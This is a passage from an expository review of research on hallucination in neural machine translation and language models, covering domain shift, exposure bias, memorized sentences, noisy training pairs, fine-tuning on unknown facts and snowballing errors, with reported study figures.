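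A system that lacks a word tends to fail more mildly. In a well-trained German–English system, Koehn and Knowles found that accuracy was lowest, at 52.2%, for words that occurred exactly once in the training data. It was higher, at 60.1%, for words that never occurred, probably because many of those were names, which the system can copy. The system mistranslated one unfamiliar verb, so "police closed in on him" became "police stabbed him". The result is fluent and false but, unlike "Switches to paused", it is still about the police and a man. The argument from singletons predicts this kind of error for single words.

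In 2018 the public noticed something similar in Google Translate. *Google Translate's AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that Reddit users had been typing "dog" repeatedly and translating it from languages such as Hawaiian. Vice's technology site Motherboard reported that translating "dog" typed 19 times from Maori produced a passage about the Doomsday Clock, the end times and the return of Jesus. Translating strings of "ag" from Somali produced phrases about cubits and the sons of Gershon, which resemble verses in Exodus and Numbers.

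Alexander Rush, then at Harvard, told Motherboard that a neural system learns to produce something that looks like human language whatever its input. Sean Colbath of BBN Technologies said that Somali, Hawaiian and Maori have relatively little translated text, so Google might have trained on the Bible. Google's spokesperson attributed the outputs to nonsense input and declined to say whether the training data included religious texts. These explanations fit the experiments well, but neither scientist could inspect the system. The input was both meaningless and in a language with little data, so we can't tell from this episode whether one condition or both caused the outputs.

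Müller and colleagues repeated the medical experiment with the Transformer, a newer network design. On unfamiliar text, their neural system had caught up with the statistical one in BLEU (11.7 against 11.8), but their judge found 84% of its translations inadequate, compared with 57% for the statistical system.

One of their examples shows how a system can follow the words it has already written instead of the source. The German sentence puts production in Turkey at 1.3% of Chinese production. The medical system garbled "Turkey" but otherwise did well until it reached "Chinese", which it followed with "hamster ovary (CHO) cell". Chinese hamster ovary cells are a standard laboratory material, so "hamster" is a likely word after "Chinese" in medical text, but nothing in the German sentence supported it.

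Of the remedies with hallucination counts, *reconstruction* worked best. During training, the system must recover the German sentence from its own English translation, so it is penalized when the translation loses the German content. Hallucinations on unfamiliar text fell from 35% to 29%. Training a second system on the first one's translations gave 33%, and varying how the software splits words into pieces gave 37%. With one judge and about 400 unfamiliar sentences per system, a two-point change means little, and even a six-point change is close to what chance could produce. Reconstruction also made the output less fluent, which can lower the count without improving accuracy, because only fluent translations count as hallucinations. But the share of inadequate translations also fell by five points, so most of the improvement was probably real.

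### One inserted word

Detached output can also occur on familiar text. Agarwal and colleagues, whose 2018 paper researchers usually cite as Lee et al., provoked it by adding a single token (a word or piece of a word) to an ordinary source sentence. According to *Hallucination*, a set of online notes on the paper, they kept only sentences that the system translated reasonably well, then inserted one token into each and translated it again. They counted a hallucination if the second translation had almost no words in common with the first.

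The comparison uses an adjusted BLEU score based only on shared words and word pairs. The first translation must score above 0.09 against the human translation, and the second must score below about 0.01 against the first. The inserted tokens came from the 100 most common, the 100 rarest, 100 in between, and punctuation. They went at the start, at the end, just before the end or somewhere in the middle.

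Agarwal and colleagues could make the system hallucinate on 73% of test sentences with greedy search and 48% with beam search. A sentence counts if at least one insertion causes a hallucination, and with 300 or more tokens and four positions, there may have been over a thousand attempts per sentence. These figures are therefore not directly comparable to the 35% reported by Müller and colleagues, which measures how often a system fails on unaltered text.

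Agarwal and colleagues tried several standard ways to prevent overfitting, and none worked as well as adding a perturbed copy of every sentence to the training data. But this protected the system best when the perturbing tokens were of the types, and in the positions, that it had seen in training. This suggests that the system had learned to ignore particular perturbations and had not become more faithful to its source in general.

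They also tested whether the decoder is unstable, meaning that a tiny change in its starting state can produce a completely different output. If so, a network whose design rules out chaotic behaviour should hallucinate less. According to the notes, it hallucinated significantly more. The replacement network used different internal units, so this was not a clean test, but the result counts against instability as the main explanation. A very small Transformer hallucinated on about 15% of sentences, far less often than the older design.

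### Training on the system's own output

Wang and Sennrich tested exposure bias directly by changing the training method. They first trained a medical system by teacher forcing and then continued on the same medical data with *minimum risk training*. In this method the system writes its own candidate translations, and a score compares each complete candidate with the human translation. For a source x with human translation y, the quantity to minimize is

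risk = Σ P(y′ | x) · Δ(y′, y)

The sum runs over the possible translations y′, and training adds up the result over all sentence pairs. Δ is the loss, here 1 minus a smoothed BLEU score, so it is near 0 for a close match and near 1 for an unrelated sentence. Nobody can sum over every possible translation, so Wang and Sennrich drew four candidates at random for each source and rescaled their probabilities:

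weight(y′) = P(y′ | x)^α / Σ P(y″ | x)^α

They set α to 0.005, which makes the weights almost equal. A candidate 10^20 times as probable as another gets only 1.26 times the weight.

Suppose the four candidate translations have losses of 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. With roughly equal weights, the average loss is about 0.875, so training makes the first candidate more probable and the other three less probable. An unrelated leaflet sentence has a loss near 1, so training makes it less probable whenever the sample contains a better candidate, a signal that teacher forcing does not provide.

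Two people who knew both languages judged the translations. As in the Müller study, a translation counted as a hallucination if it was inadequate but at least partly fluent. The judges' agreement was moderate, at 0.54 for adequacy and 0.44 for fluency on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the percentage of translations of unfamiliar text that were hallucinations. *Label smoothing* is a common adjustment that stops a system from putting all its probability on one word.

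| Training | Beam size 1 | Beam size 4 | Beam size 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 28% | 35% | 37% |
| The same, then minimum risk training | 24% | 29% | 33% |
| Teacher forcing with label smoothing | 27% | 33% | 39% |
| The same, then minimum risk training | 24% | 26% | 32% |

At beam size 4, the two teacher-forced systems hallucinated on 33–35% of unfamiliar sentences and on 1–2% of medical ones. Minimum risk training lowered the rate on unfamiliar sentences from 35% to 29% without label smoothing and from 33% to 26% with it. Both reductions were statistically significant, with 500 sentences judged per system. About four in five of the hallucinations remained, so exposure bias is at most a partial cause. Moving from medical to other text had a far larger effect than changing the training method.

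Individual examples suggest that the improvement was sometimes real and sometimes partial. "Wir haben ihn gefunden" ("We found him") was first translated as "Do not pass it" and later as "We have found it". The sentence about the deniers, first translated as a warning against driving, became "Do not apply to dleugner". Wang and Sennrich prefer this to the original hallucination because it at least contains an attempt at "Ableugner", but it is still wrong. It was no longer counted as a hallucination partly because it was less fluent.

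Minimum risk training also changes more than exposure bias. It scores the whole sentence instead of penalizing each word, and it adds further training. Wang and Sennrich did not test any of these changes alone, so the six or seven points they report measure the combined effect.

They also measured word probabilities, pairing the correct translation of each unfamiliar sentence with a *distractor*, a random sentence of the same length from the medical test set. They fed each text to the system word by word and recorded the probability of every next word. The teacher-forced system clearly preferred the correct translation only for the first few words. After that, it gave the distractor's words about the same probability, although the distractor was unrelated to the source. Minimum risk training raised the later probabilities of both texts, but more for the correct translation, so the system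 now preferred it at least slightly at every step.

This is what one would expect of a decoder that relies too little on its source once a sentence is under way. It also meets the condition for the squared error bound, which is that the system does not recover from a bad start. However, the distractors were medical English, which was familiar to the system, while the correct translations came from unfamiliar kinds of text, so some of the distractors' probability may reflect their phrasing. Attribution studies address this more directly by estimating how much each prediction depends on the source.

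### Why a wider search can find worse translations

In every row of the table, hallucinations become more common as the beam widens. The distractor probabilities suggest why. A faithful translation could have a probability of 0.2 for each word, while a leaflet sentence has 0.02 for its first word and 0.25 for each later word. Greedy search drops the leaflet sentence at the first word. A wide beam may keep it, and from the twelfth word onwards the leaflet sentence has the higher total probability. Going from beam size 1 to 50 raised hallucinations by 44% in relative terms with teacher forcing and label smoothing, and by 33% after minimum risk training.

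Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite: beam search produced fewer hallucinations than greedy search. The two results may be compatible. Agarwal and colleagues used sentences of a familiar kind, apart from one token, and Wang and Sennrich observed that on familiar text the opening words of a correct translation are far more probable than those of a distractor. Beam search can then recover a good translation that greedy search would lose through one bad choice. On unfamiliar text the good translation has a smaller advantage in probability, so beam search is less able to recover it.

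Worse results from wider beams have other explanations, not all of which involve hallucination. Koehn and Knowles found that quality fell beyond an optimal beam size, which ranged from 4 to about 30 depending on the language pair, and attributed this mainly to translations that were too short. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) linked the problem to noisy training data, including pairs whose "translation" is a copy of the source. In Wang and Sennrich's results, both BLEU and hallucinations rose between beam sizes 1 and 4, so a falling BLEU score is a poor measure of hallucination.

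### The dispute over exposure bias

Before Wang and Sennrich's experiment, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2018) argued in *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* that researchers overstated the role of accumulating errors. The usual evidence for that role was that the second half of a translation is less accurate than the first. Wu and colleagues also trained systems to write from right to left. If accumulated errors were the main cause of the difference in accuracy, these systems should do worse on the left half, which they write last. In German–English, the left half still scored higher (9.41 BLEU against 7.83), as it did in the other two language pairs in this experiment.

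Wu and colleagues then supplied the correct preceding words while the system was translating, which removes accumulated errors. In all eight systems tested, the half that the system wrote later gained more. For English–Chinese from left to right, the first half gained 1.70 BLEU and the second 2.64. Accumulated errors therefore do some harm, but these gains probably exaggerate it, because the correct words also reveal which of several good phrasings the human translator chose. Even with this help, the left half remained better in English, German and Chinese, and the right half in Japanese. They attribute this to sentence structure, since English tends to put its more predictable material first and Japanese last.

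Their study does not contradict Wang and Sennrich, because it measured a gradual loss of accuracy on standard test sets, not output unrelated to the source. Wang and Sennrich see exposure bias as a modest problem on familiar text that becomes serious under domain shift. Minimum risk training indeed brought no consistent benefit on their in-domain medical test set.

A second dispute concerns what the remedy does. Choshen and colleagues reported in 2020 that reinforcement learning improved translation about as much when every output received the same reward, and suspected that it merely raised the probability of words that were already likely. Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the comparison with a system trained on one public collection, using scores for its translations of sentences from another.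 Minimum risk training raised BLEU from 20.35 to 27.08. A simpler method, which scores one sampled translation at a time, gained up to 4.5 points. Constant rewards and training on the system's own translations without scores each gained about 0.1 points at best.

This result bears on the exposure-bias account. Training a system on its own outputs means it no longer sees only correct words, but that change alone had almost no benefit. The system improved only when its outputs were also scored for quality, so it may need to train on its own mistakes, but it also needs a signal that identifies them as mistakes.

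Kiegeland and Kreutzer regard their results as support for Wang and Sennrich, partly because wide beams did less damage after reinforcement learning. But they did not count hallucinations, and their systems were trained using scores on the new kind of text, whereas Wang and Sennrich's had no training on it. One of their comparisons even weighs against Wang and Sennrich. Ordinary teacher forcing on human translations from the new collection reached 29.38 BLEU, more than any reinforcement method, and rose slightly to 29.48 with a beam of 50. Teacher forcing had more information to learn from than the reinforcement methods, and the original loss from a wide beam was only 0.25 points. Still, the wide beam stopped lowering the score once the training text matched the test, even though the system kept its exposure bias.

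### Memorized sentences

*The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt, 2021) proposed that one inserted word makes a system hallucinate on some familiar sentences and not others because the system has memorized the vulnerable ones. Domain shift and exposure bias don't explain this difference. The paper built on Vitaly Feldman's theory about data with a *long tail*, in which many kinds of example each occur only a few times. Memorizing a rare example in such data can be the best way to handle others like it, so a well-trained system will memorize some of its data.

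To measure memorization of a sentence pair i, Raunak and colleagues compared systems trained with and without it:

memorization(i) = average score on i when i was in the training data − average score on i when it was not

Raunak and colleagues trained ten systems, each on a random 101,000 of 160,000 German–English sentence pairs, and considered only pairs that at least two of the ten had not been trained on. They scored translations by the overlap of their character sequences with those of the human translation. A memorization value near 1 means that a system translates a sentence well only if it was trained on that pair. The German for "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble" had a value of 0.94. Other highly memorized pairs contained arithmetic or repeated commands.

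Raunak and colleagues then ran a version of the insertion test on the 100 most memorized pairs and 100 random others. They inserted each of 30 common words at the start of each source sentence, the position that Agarwal and colleagues had found most reliable for causing hallucinations. At least one insertion produced a hallucination in 51 of the memorized sentences and 1 of the random ones. In total, 431 insertions produced hallucinations in the memorized group and 1 did in the random group, out of at most 3,000 in each. When memorization was measured by BLEU instead, the comparison was 42 to 2, and when it was measured by exact matches, 8 to 4.

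Plausibly, the system has learned to recognize such a source as a whole instead of translating it from parts, and an extra word prevents this recognition. But memorized sentences are also unusual, and that alone might make them fragile. The evidence is correlational because Raunak and colleagues selected sentences by their memorization value rather than inducing memorization experimentally.

This failure somewhat resembles confabulation, since rarity in the training data matters in both. But the translation system had stored the rare pair and could reproduce it, and it failed when the input changed.

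### Mismatched sentence pairs

Raunak and colleagues also tested whether errors in the training data cause failures on ordinary, unaltered sentences. Web-based collections of translations contain mismatched pairs because the software that matches sentences across languages makes mistakes. They added 21,000 false pairs, in four patterns, to the 160,000 good ones, so that about 12% of the total was false. They had each system translate 21 test sentences and checked the output by hand.

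| False pairs added | German–English | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations | No hallucinations |
| Different sources, different targets | 7 of 21 hallucinated | 3 of 21 hallucinated |
| Different sources, the same 21 targets | 9 of 21 hallucinated, 8 as exact copies of a training sentence | 2 of 21 hallucinated, both exact copies |
| The same 21 sources, different targets | 16 of 21 oscillatory | 10 of 21 oscillatory |
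| The same 21 pairs, each repeated 1,000 times | All 21 false translations reproduced | All 21 false translations reproduced |

The pattern of errors in the training data determined the kind of failure. One test sentence describes an unpleasant situation that "we" want to avoid in future. The system trained on many different sources paired with the same few targets produced a detached translation, a football player's remark about a victory. The test sentence was not in that system's training data. The system trained on one source paired with a thousand different targets produced a ramble about the US, "the past two decades" and "the past" again.

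When a thousand different source sentences are paired with the same target, the system can reduce its training loss by representing those sources alike. Such false pairs may be one reason an encoder merges sentences that mean different things. When one source is paired with a thousand different targets, the source no longer indicates what to write. The best available prediction is then a blend of common English words, which can easily fall into repeating loops. In German–English, this second noise pattern produced 76% oscillatory output.

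This hardly showed up in BLEU scores on an ordinary test set, so a developer who checked only those scores would not have noticed a problem. The German–English system trained without false pairs scored 33.65, and the four trained with them scored between 33.26 and 34.03.

The experiment made failure rather easy, though. The good training pairs came from one collection and the false pairs from another. The 21 test sentences resembled those in the second collection, so every similar example the systems had seen was wrong. Real collections mix good and bad pairs of the same kind, so the same share of errors would probably do less damage. With only 21 test sentences, the difference between 7 and 9 hallucinations is also not meaningful, but the difference between 16 oscillatory outputs and none is hard to attribute to luck.

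Developers can spread such errors further when they train one system on the output of another. Raunak and colleagues examined two common ways of doing this. In *distillation*, one system retranslates the training sources and a second system learns from the result. In *back-translation*, a system translates ordinary target-language text into the source language to create more training pairs. To search so much output, they wrote a detector that takes the 1% of translations least similar in meaning to their sources and flags any that repeat phrases too often or appear for several different sources.

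The detector flagged 41 of the original human translations. It flagged 120 after distillation through a system trained without added noise, and 688 after distillation through the system trained on different sources with the same targets. In back-translations of a million sentences, it flagged 7,280 for that noise pattern, close to its maximum of 10,000, but only 3 and 12 for the two patterns with repeated sources. The detector caught few oscillatory outputs, so these low counts do not show that those systems were safe. Raunak and colleagues did not train new systems on the contaminated data and count the hallucinations they produced.

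### How far the results extend

All these systems were small. Raunak and colleagues trained a system with 42 million parameters on 160,000 sentence pairs. Müller and colleagues used medical data with 1.1 million pairs, which Wang and Sennrich also used. A researcher can train ten small systems to find out what each sentence contributes, which would be too expensive with a large model. But the main cause of hallucination in small systems need not be the main cause in larger ones. Domain shift, in particular, affects large translation models much less.

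Raunak and colleagues argue that their findings should carry over to larger datasets, because rare expressions remain rare however large a collection grows, and collecting text from the web at scale brings in mismatched pairs. This is a reasonable argument that both problems will exist in larger datasets, but their experiments give little indication of how large the problems will be, because they fixed the amount of noise and never varied the amount of good data.

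The results also don't show how much each cause contributes to hallucination, because no experiment in this series varied both the training method and the mismatched sentence pairs. Wang and Sennrich's medical data may have contained mismatched pairs. If so, some of the hallucinations that remained after minimum risk training came from the data, and a better training method could not have removed their cause. Most of the interventions also acted on the link between a source sentence and its translation, by matching the kind of text, rewarding faithful output or corrupting the pairs. Closed-book questions have no source text, so experiments on confabulation have had to manipulate what the model has learned instead.

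## Experiments on missing knowledge and compounding errors in language models

Researchers can study missing knowledge by *fine-tuning* a language model, which means training a pretrained model further on a smaller set of examples. They can first check which facts the model has, then choose examples that rely on facts it has or lacks. To study compounding errors, they change or inspect the words a model has already written and see how it continues.

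### Training on facts the model lacks

By 2023 several researchers suspected that fine-tuning encourages confabulation. People or other models write the answers in a fine-tuning set, and those answers can contain facts the model never learned in pretraining. Training then rewards the model for stating facts it does not know, and the model may learn to do the same on other questions.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S with short factual questions. To classify each fact as known or unknown, they asked the question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set they took the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples, giving 170 answers per question. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right, and as highly known if the most probable answer was right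 with all ten sets. One unknown fact was that Benedict is in Hubbard County. The model answered with Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, which are all wrong but are places, as the question required.

They kept the size of the fine-tuning set fixed and varied the share of unknown facts. The test questions were about other facts, so a correct answer had to come from pretraining. The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. If training stopped when performance peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes the model had learned them all, and its test accuracy was lower. A linear fit summarizes the relationship:

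accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (learned known facts as a share of the set) − 8.3 × (learned unknown facts as a share of the set)

Switching a tenth of the training set from known to unknown facts therefore lowers accuracy by about 1.6 points once the model has learned the whole set. After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, the model answered 55.8% of highly known test questions correctly, compared with 98.4% after the same training on highly known facts.

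Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented the decline. When half the training set was unknown, this raised accuracy after long training from 38.8% to 61.8% on the questions the model answered, but the model answered only 55.6% of all questions. Over all questions, correct answers fell from 38.8% to about 34%, and wrong ones fell from 61.2% to about 21%.

### Habit or interference

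Gekhman and colleagues also tested the model on kinds of fact that were not in the fine-tuning set. After learning the locations of unfamiliar places, the model was less accurate on questions such as who founded a company. They took this as a sign that it had learned a general habit of answering without support. However, they tested only one model, and a later experiment points to another explanation for much of the drop in accuracy.

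Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In the smallest Qwen model, accuracy on highly known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned 8,000 unknown facts. Accuracy did not show a similar drop without the unknown facts.

Kaplan and colleagues then trained models on invented facts, some about names that resemble real ones, such as a city called "Bergadena" in Greece, and others about random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb42". Both kinds should teach the model a habit of answering without support, because it has no prior support for either. But only the name-like facts caused much forgetting, which grew sharply with their number. With random identifiers, the model forgot almost nothing even after a million new facts, which is also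 evidence against a simple shortage of memory. They conclude that a main cause is interference, in which storing a location for Bergadena also alters what the model has stored about similar names, such as Milan.

Two further results fit this explanation. When only the model's attention layers, which move information between words, were updated, the model saw the same unsupported answers in training but learned only 1% of them, and it kept 93% accuracy on the other facts. When the model was penalized for drifting from the predictions of an earlier copy of itself, it learned the new facts and lost only about 2 points of accuracy. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports an effect similar to interference, in which newly learned answers became more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

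This does not fully refute the habit explanation, because Kaplan and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had answered the question correctly before fine-tuning. They measured forgetting, but the original worry was also about questions the model could never answer.

### What a model says when it has no answer

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied those questions. They reasoned that a model can lower its training loss on unfamiliar examples without learning the facts. It only has to learn the response that does best on average across them, which they call an intelligent "blind guess":

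blind guess = the distribution P over answers that minimizes Σ loss(P, target i)

The sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples. P doesn't depend on the question, so the model can output it for any question it recognizes as unfamiliar.

Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions with answers A to D. In one training set, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over the four letters, while those to unfamiliar questions were split evenly between B and C. On new questions, the model tended to predict the correct letter when the question was familiar. As questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards 50% B and 50% C. The predictions moved towards 25% for each letter when the correct answers to the unfamiliar training questions were spread evenly over all four.

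On open-ended trivia questions, models trained on the true answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. Models trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions gave that answer more often as new questions became less familiar. This effect depended on which training questions had the "I don't know" label, because a control model trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, assigned to questions at random, abstained at a rate unrelated to familiarity.

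Reinforcement learning gave the same pattern. In one multiple-choice experiment, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four letters scored −1.75 points on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when abstaining also lost 3 points, but abstained when there was no penalty for doing so.

These experiments support a specific form of the proposed mechanism, in which training a model on answers it has no basis for shapes the sort of answer it gives when it lacks the relevant information. The blind guess explains the model's errors about facts it never learned, while errors about facts it once had come from interference.

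The blind guess is also the closest parallel in the fine-tuning experiments to detached translation. Kang and colleagues cite earlier work on networks without pretraining, whose predictions drift towards a constant that reflects the training data as a whole as inputs become less familiar. A medical translation system that responds to a verse of the Koran with a line from a leaflet may be doing the same thing. But its output doesn't even keep the subject of the input, whereas the model asked about Benedict still named a place. Kang and colleagues similarly distinguish plausible false answers, which models give to questions beyond their pretraining, from nonsensical ones, which they give to inputs unlike their fine-tuning data. They studied only the plausible kind. Detached translation under domain shift looks more like the nonsensical kind, since the system is translating text unlike anything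 in its task training.

Some closed-book errors may be closer to neglect of a source. *PRISM* (2026) summarizes work by Ghosal and colleagues in which fine-tuning on poorly stored facts suppressed cues about the subject of the question. The model then gave generic, plausible answers even when it had the relevant knowledge. Here the model neglects the name in the question, which is part of its input. In a different setting, *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports errors that missing knowledge cannot explain, in which models take a shortcut to an answer although separate questions show that they have the relevant facts.

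### Matching the training data to the model

If unsupported answers in fine-tuning data matter in practice, removing them from realistic data should reduce false claims. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,468 conversations written by volunteers. The researchers split each answer into separate claims and asked the base model, Qwen 3 4B, five questions about each claim, twice. They kept a claim if the model's answers to at least two questions supported it and its answers to no more than two contradicted it. They kept about 79% of the claims that needed factual knowledge. Another model then rewrote the original answers without the rejected claims.

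The table shows results on 500 requests for biographies, checked against Wikipedia.

| Fine-tuning answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Base model's own, unfiltered | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Base model's own, kept only where Wikipedia supports them | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Original, minus claims the base model cannot recall | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

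After fine-tuning on data without the claims it could not recall, the model made much more reliable statements, but it refused half the requests and gave half as many true claims. Nearly all the refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary fine-tuned model had made false claims. This is roughly what the blind-guess account predicts, because the rewritten data contained refusals wherever too little remained to answer the question. It is less clear how much the model improved at the biographies it did write, since it had refused many of the hardest ones.

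### How often a fact appears

The singleton theorem predicts more false statements when more facts appear only once in training. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested this by controlling how often each fact was repeated. They began with a simple model that generates film records (actor, co-star, film, director, genre, year) and chooses each entry based only on the previous one. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records rose from about 0 to about 50%. Miscalibration also rose, so a share of false records below the share of facts seen once is consistent with the theorem. Some of these errors must also come from the model's use of only the previous entry, since it chooses the year from the genre without using the film's title.

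They then fine-tuned four larger models, two T5 and two GPT-2, on invented biographies. Again, fewer singletons meant fewer false statements. They also deliberately made the models overconfident by repeating a small part of the training data. In the smallest T5 model, repeating 5% of the biographies ten times late in training cut false statements by about 40%. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased false statements, and early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%. Most chat models are built like GPT-2, with no separate encoder, so the smaller figure is probably the better guide for them.

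The 40% reduction also applies only when the model isn't asked about a particular person. When Miao and Kearns asked the T5 model for a particular person's details, its accuracy stayed about the same as before the repetition, while ordinary training kept improving it. The model apparently wrote more often about people it had learned well, which wouldn't help a user who wants the birthday of someone who appeared only once in the training data.

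Rarity in the training data therefore has somewhat different effects in the two fields. Single rare words in translation are the closest match to rare facts, but whole sentences differ. A language model can answer a closed-book question about a rare fact only if it has memorized that fact, so repetition in training helps. A translation model doesn't need to memorize whole sentences, and the sentence pairs it had memorized were the most likely to produce hallucinations when researchers inserted a word into the source.

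### Whether errors accumulate in open-ended text

The medical translator's errors seemed to grow because it continued from its own wrong words. Two studies of general language models from before the chat era tested whether the same thing happens in open-ended writing, and their findings conflict.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, trained a Transformer on Wikipedia text and had it continue both real passages and passages it had generated. If exposure bias were serious, the model should continue real text much better, and the gap should widen as the passage gets longer. For passages of 20 to 60 words, automatic quality scores were at most about 1% better after real text. Human raters scored quality about 1% higher and consistency with the passage about 3% higher. Neither gap clearly widened with length.

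They also shuffled the words of real passages. This lowered the quality of the model's continuation by 6 to 10%, but the drop shrank as the model wrote more. They call this *self-recovery*, and it contradicts the worst-case bound's assumption that a system never recovers from a mistake.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, compared the smallest GPT-2 with a reference model, a GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. At each step they measured how far the two models' word probabilities differed. Let ε be the average difference when GPT-2 continues real text, and R the total difference over T words of its own text. The excess due to accumulation is then

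excess = (R − Tε)/(Tε)

Total error grew faster than length in texts of up to 512 word pieces, and Arora and colleagues describe the growth as nearly quadratic.

| Method of choosing words | Excess error | Share of repeated four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 61% | 90% |
| Beam search | 70% | 81% |
| Random sampling | 39% | 19% |
| Random sampling at higher temperature | 25% | 16% |

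A higher *temperature* makes a model more likely to choose less probable words. With greedy search, GPT-2 repeatedly wrote that the British and the Americans broke a blockade on 23 December.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. An excess of 61% is substantial, but it is far below the worst case the bound allows, in which the total over 500 words would be hundreds of times Tε. He and colleagues used random sampling and shorter passages, both of which make loops less likely. Their measures of distance between predictions also have an upper limit. The measure used by Arora and colleagues has none, so a few terrible predictions can dominate it, and their reference model is not entirely reliable because it had not trained on looping text. Most plausibly, errors accumulate weakly in short sampled text and considerably in long text from greedy or beam search, where they mostly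 appear as repetition. Neither study checked whether the generated statements were true.

### Defending a wrong answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied false statements by asking ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes/no questions that are hard to answer without intermediate steps. They wrote 500 questions about whether a number is prime, 500 about whether a US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and 500 about whether a list of flights connects two cities. The models nearly always began with "Yes" or "No" and then explained their answer. ChatGPT answered about 40% of the questions correctly on average, and GPT-4 about 17%.

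Zhang and colleagues use the term *snowballing* for cases where a model gives a wrong answer and then supports it with a false claim that it rejects when asked about that claim alone. For example, GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and gave the factors 13 and 745, whose product is 9685. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it answered no. ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false claims when asked about them separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%.

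A slight preference for one answer could produce a very high error rate in these tests, because every number in the prime set was prime and the right answer in the other two sets was always no. The right answer to the follow-up question was also always no, so a model inclined to say no would seem to recognize its mistakes even if it did not.

Asking the models to think step by step reduced errors to none on the senator questions, at most 10% on the primes and at most 30% on the flights. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining errors contained a snowballed claim. Zhang and colleagues suggested training on examples in which a wrong solution is followed by a correction. Later reasoning models write out long workings before they answer and can revise them, so the 2023 error rates are out of date. These models avoid the early "Yes" or "No" that led to most of the snowballed claims, but a mistake in the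 working can still cause errors in later steps.

Snowballing differs somewhat from exposure bias because the model's own words have not created an unfamiliar context. "No" is an ordinary way to begin an answer, and human text that begins with "No" usually goes on to defend it, a pattern the model follows too closely. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes the effect to earlier false text strengthening the learned association with a wrong continuation, much as a mention of "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely.

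The medical translator made a similar error when "Chinese" led it to write "hamster ovary cell". The translator had the German sentence, and GPT-4 could work out that 13 is not a factor, but in both cases the words already in the output influenced the next words more than this evidence did. Errors spread similarly in the two models, but this similarity does not explain why GPT-4 got the first word wrong.

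### Long answers and short ones

Newer models still become less accurate as they write. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked the claims in long answers from models of several sizes. The table shows the estimated share of unsupported claims in the Qwen3 family's answers to one set of questions. The last column applies Chakrabarti's relative increase to the starting rate.

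| Model size (parameters) | At the start | Relative increase | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | 71.8% |
| 4 billion | 26.5% | 86.6% | 49.4% |
| 14 billion | 18.7% | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | 28.1% |

Chakrabarti's conclusion that larger models are less reliable refers to the relative increase in false claims. The largest model still makes far fewer false claims at the end than the smallest does at the start. A model that begins at 63% also has less room to get worse.

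In the 8-billion-parameter model, a claim was unsupported 29% of the time after a supported claim and about 50% of the time after an unsupported one. The ratio between these rates rose with model size. Subject matter may explain some of this correlation, because writers usually put the best-known facts first and neighbouring claims can be about the same obscure episode. Chakrabarti therefore also tested an intervention. When a model's predictions diverged sharply from a stronger model's, the method reduced the spread of their disagreement while keeping its average fixed. This removed 35–74% of the false claims in the rest of the answer. When applied only between a false claim and the next claim, it prevented 21–60% of the second errors. These results are better evidence for compounding than the correlation, but the method uses a stronger model at every step, so some of the improvement may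 come from that model's knowledge.

Another test is to train a model on its own text. The second row of the biography table above comes from FLAME, a method that replaces human answers to factual requests with the base model's own. The model is then trained to continue from its own words, and the training data contains fewer unfamiliar facts, but this did not make its claims more accurate. In translation, too, training on unscored output brought almost no improvement. Filtering the model's text against Wikipedia did help, so improvement seems to depend on some signal about which statements are true.

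Short answers such as birthdays leave almost no room for errors to compound, so they should be fairly reliable if compounding were the main cause of confabulation. But the best fine-tuned model in the PaLM experiments answered only 43.6% of its short questions correctly, and the largest Qwen3 model made unsupported claims 11% of the time at the start of its answers. Exposure bias therefore cannot be a general cause of confabulation. As with the leaflet sentence, it can only make an output worse after something else has caused the first error.

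### Repetition and fabrication as fallbacks

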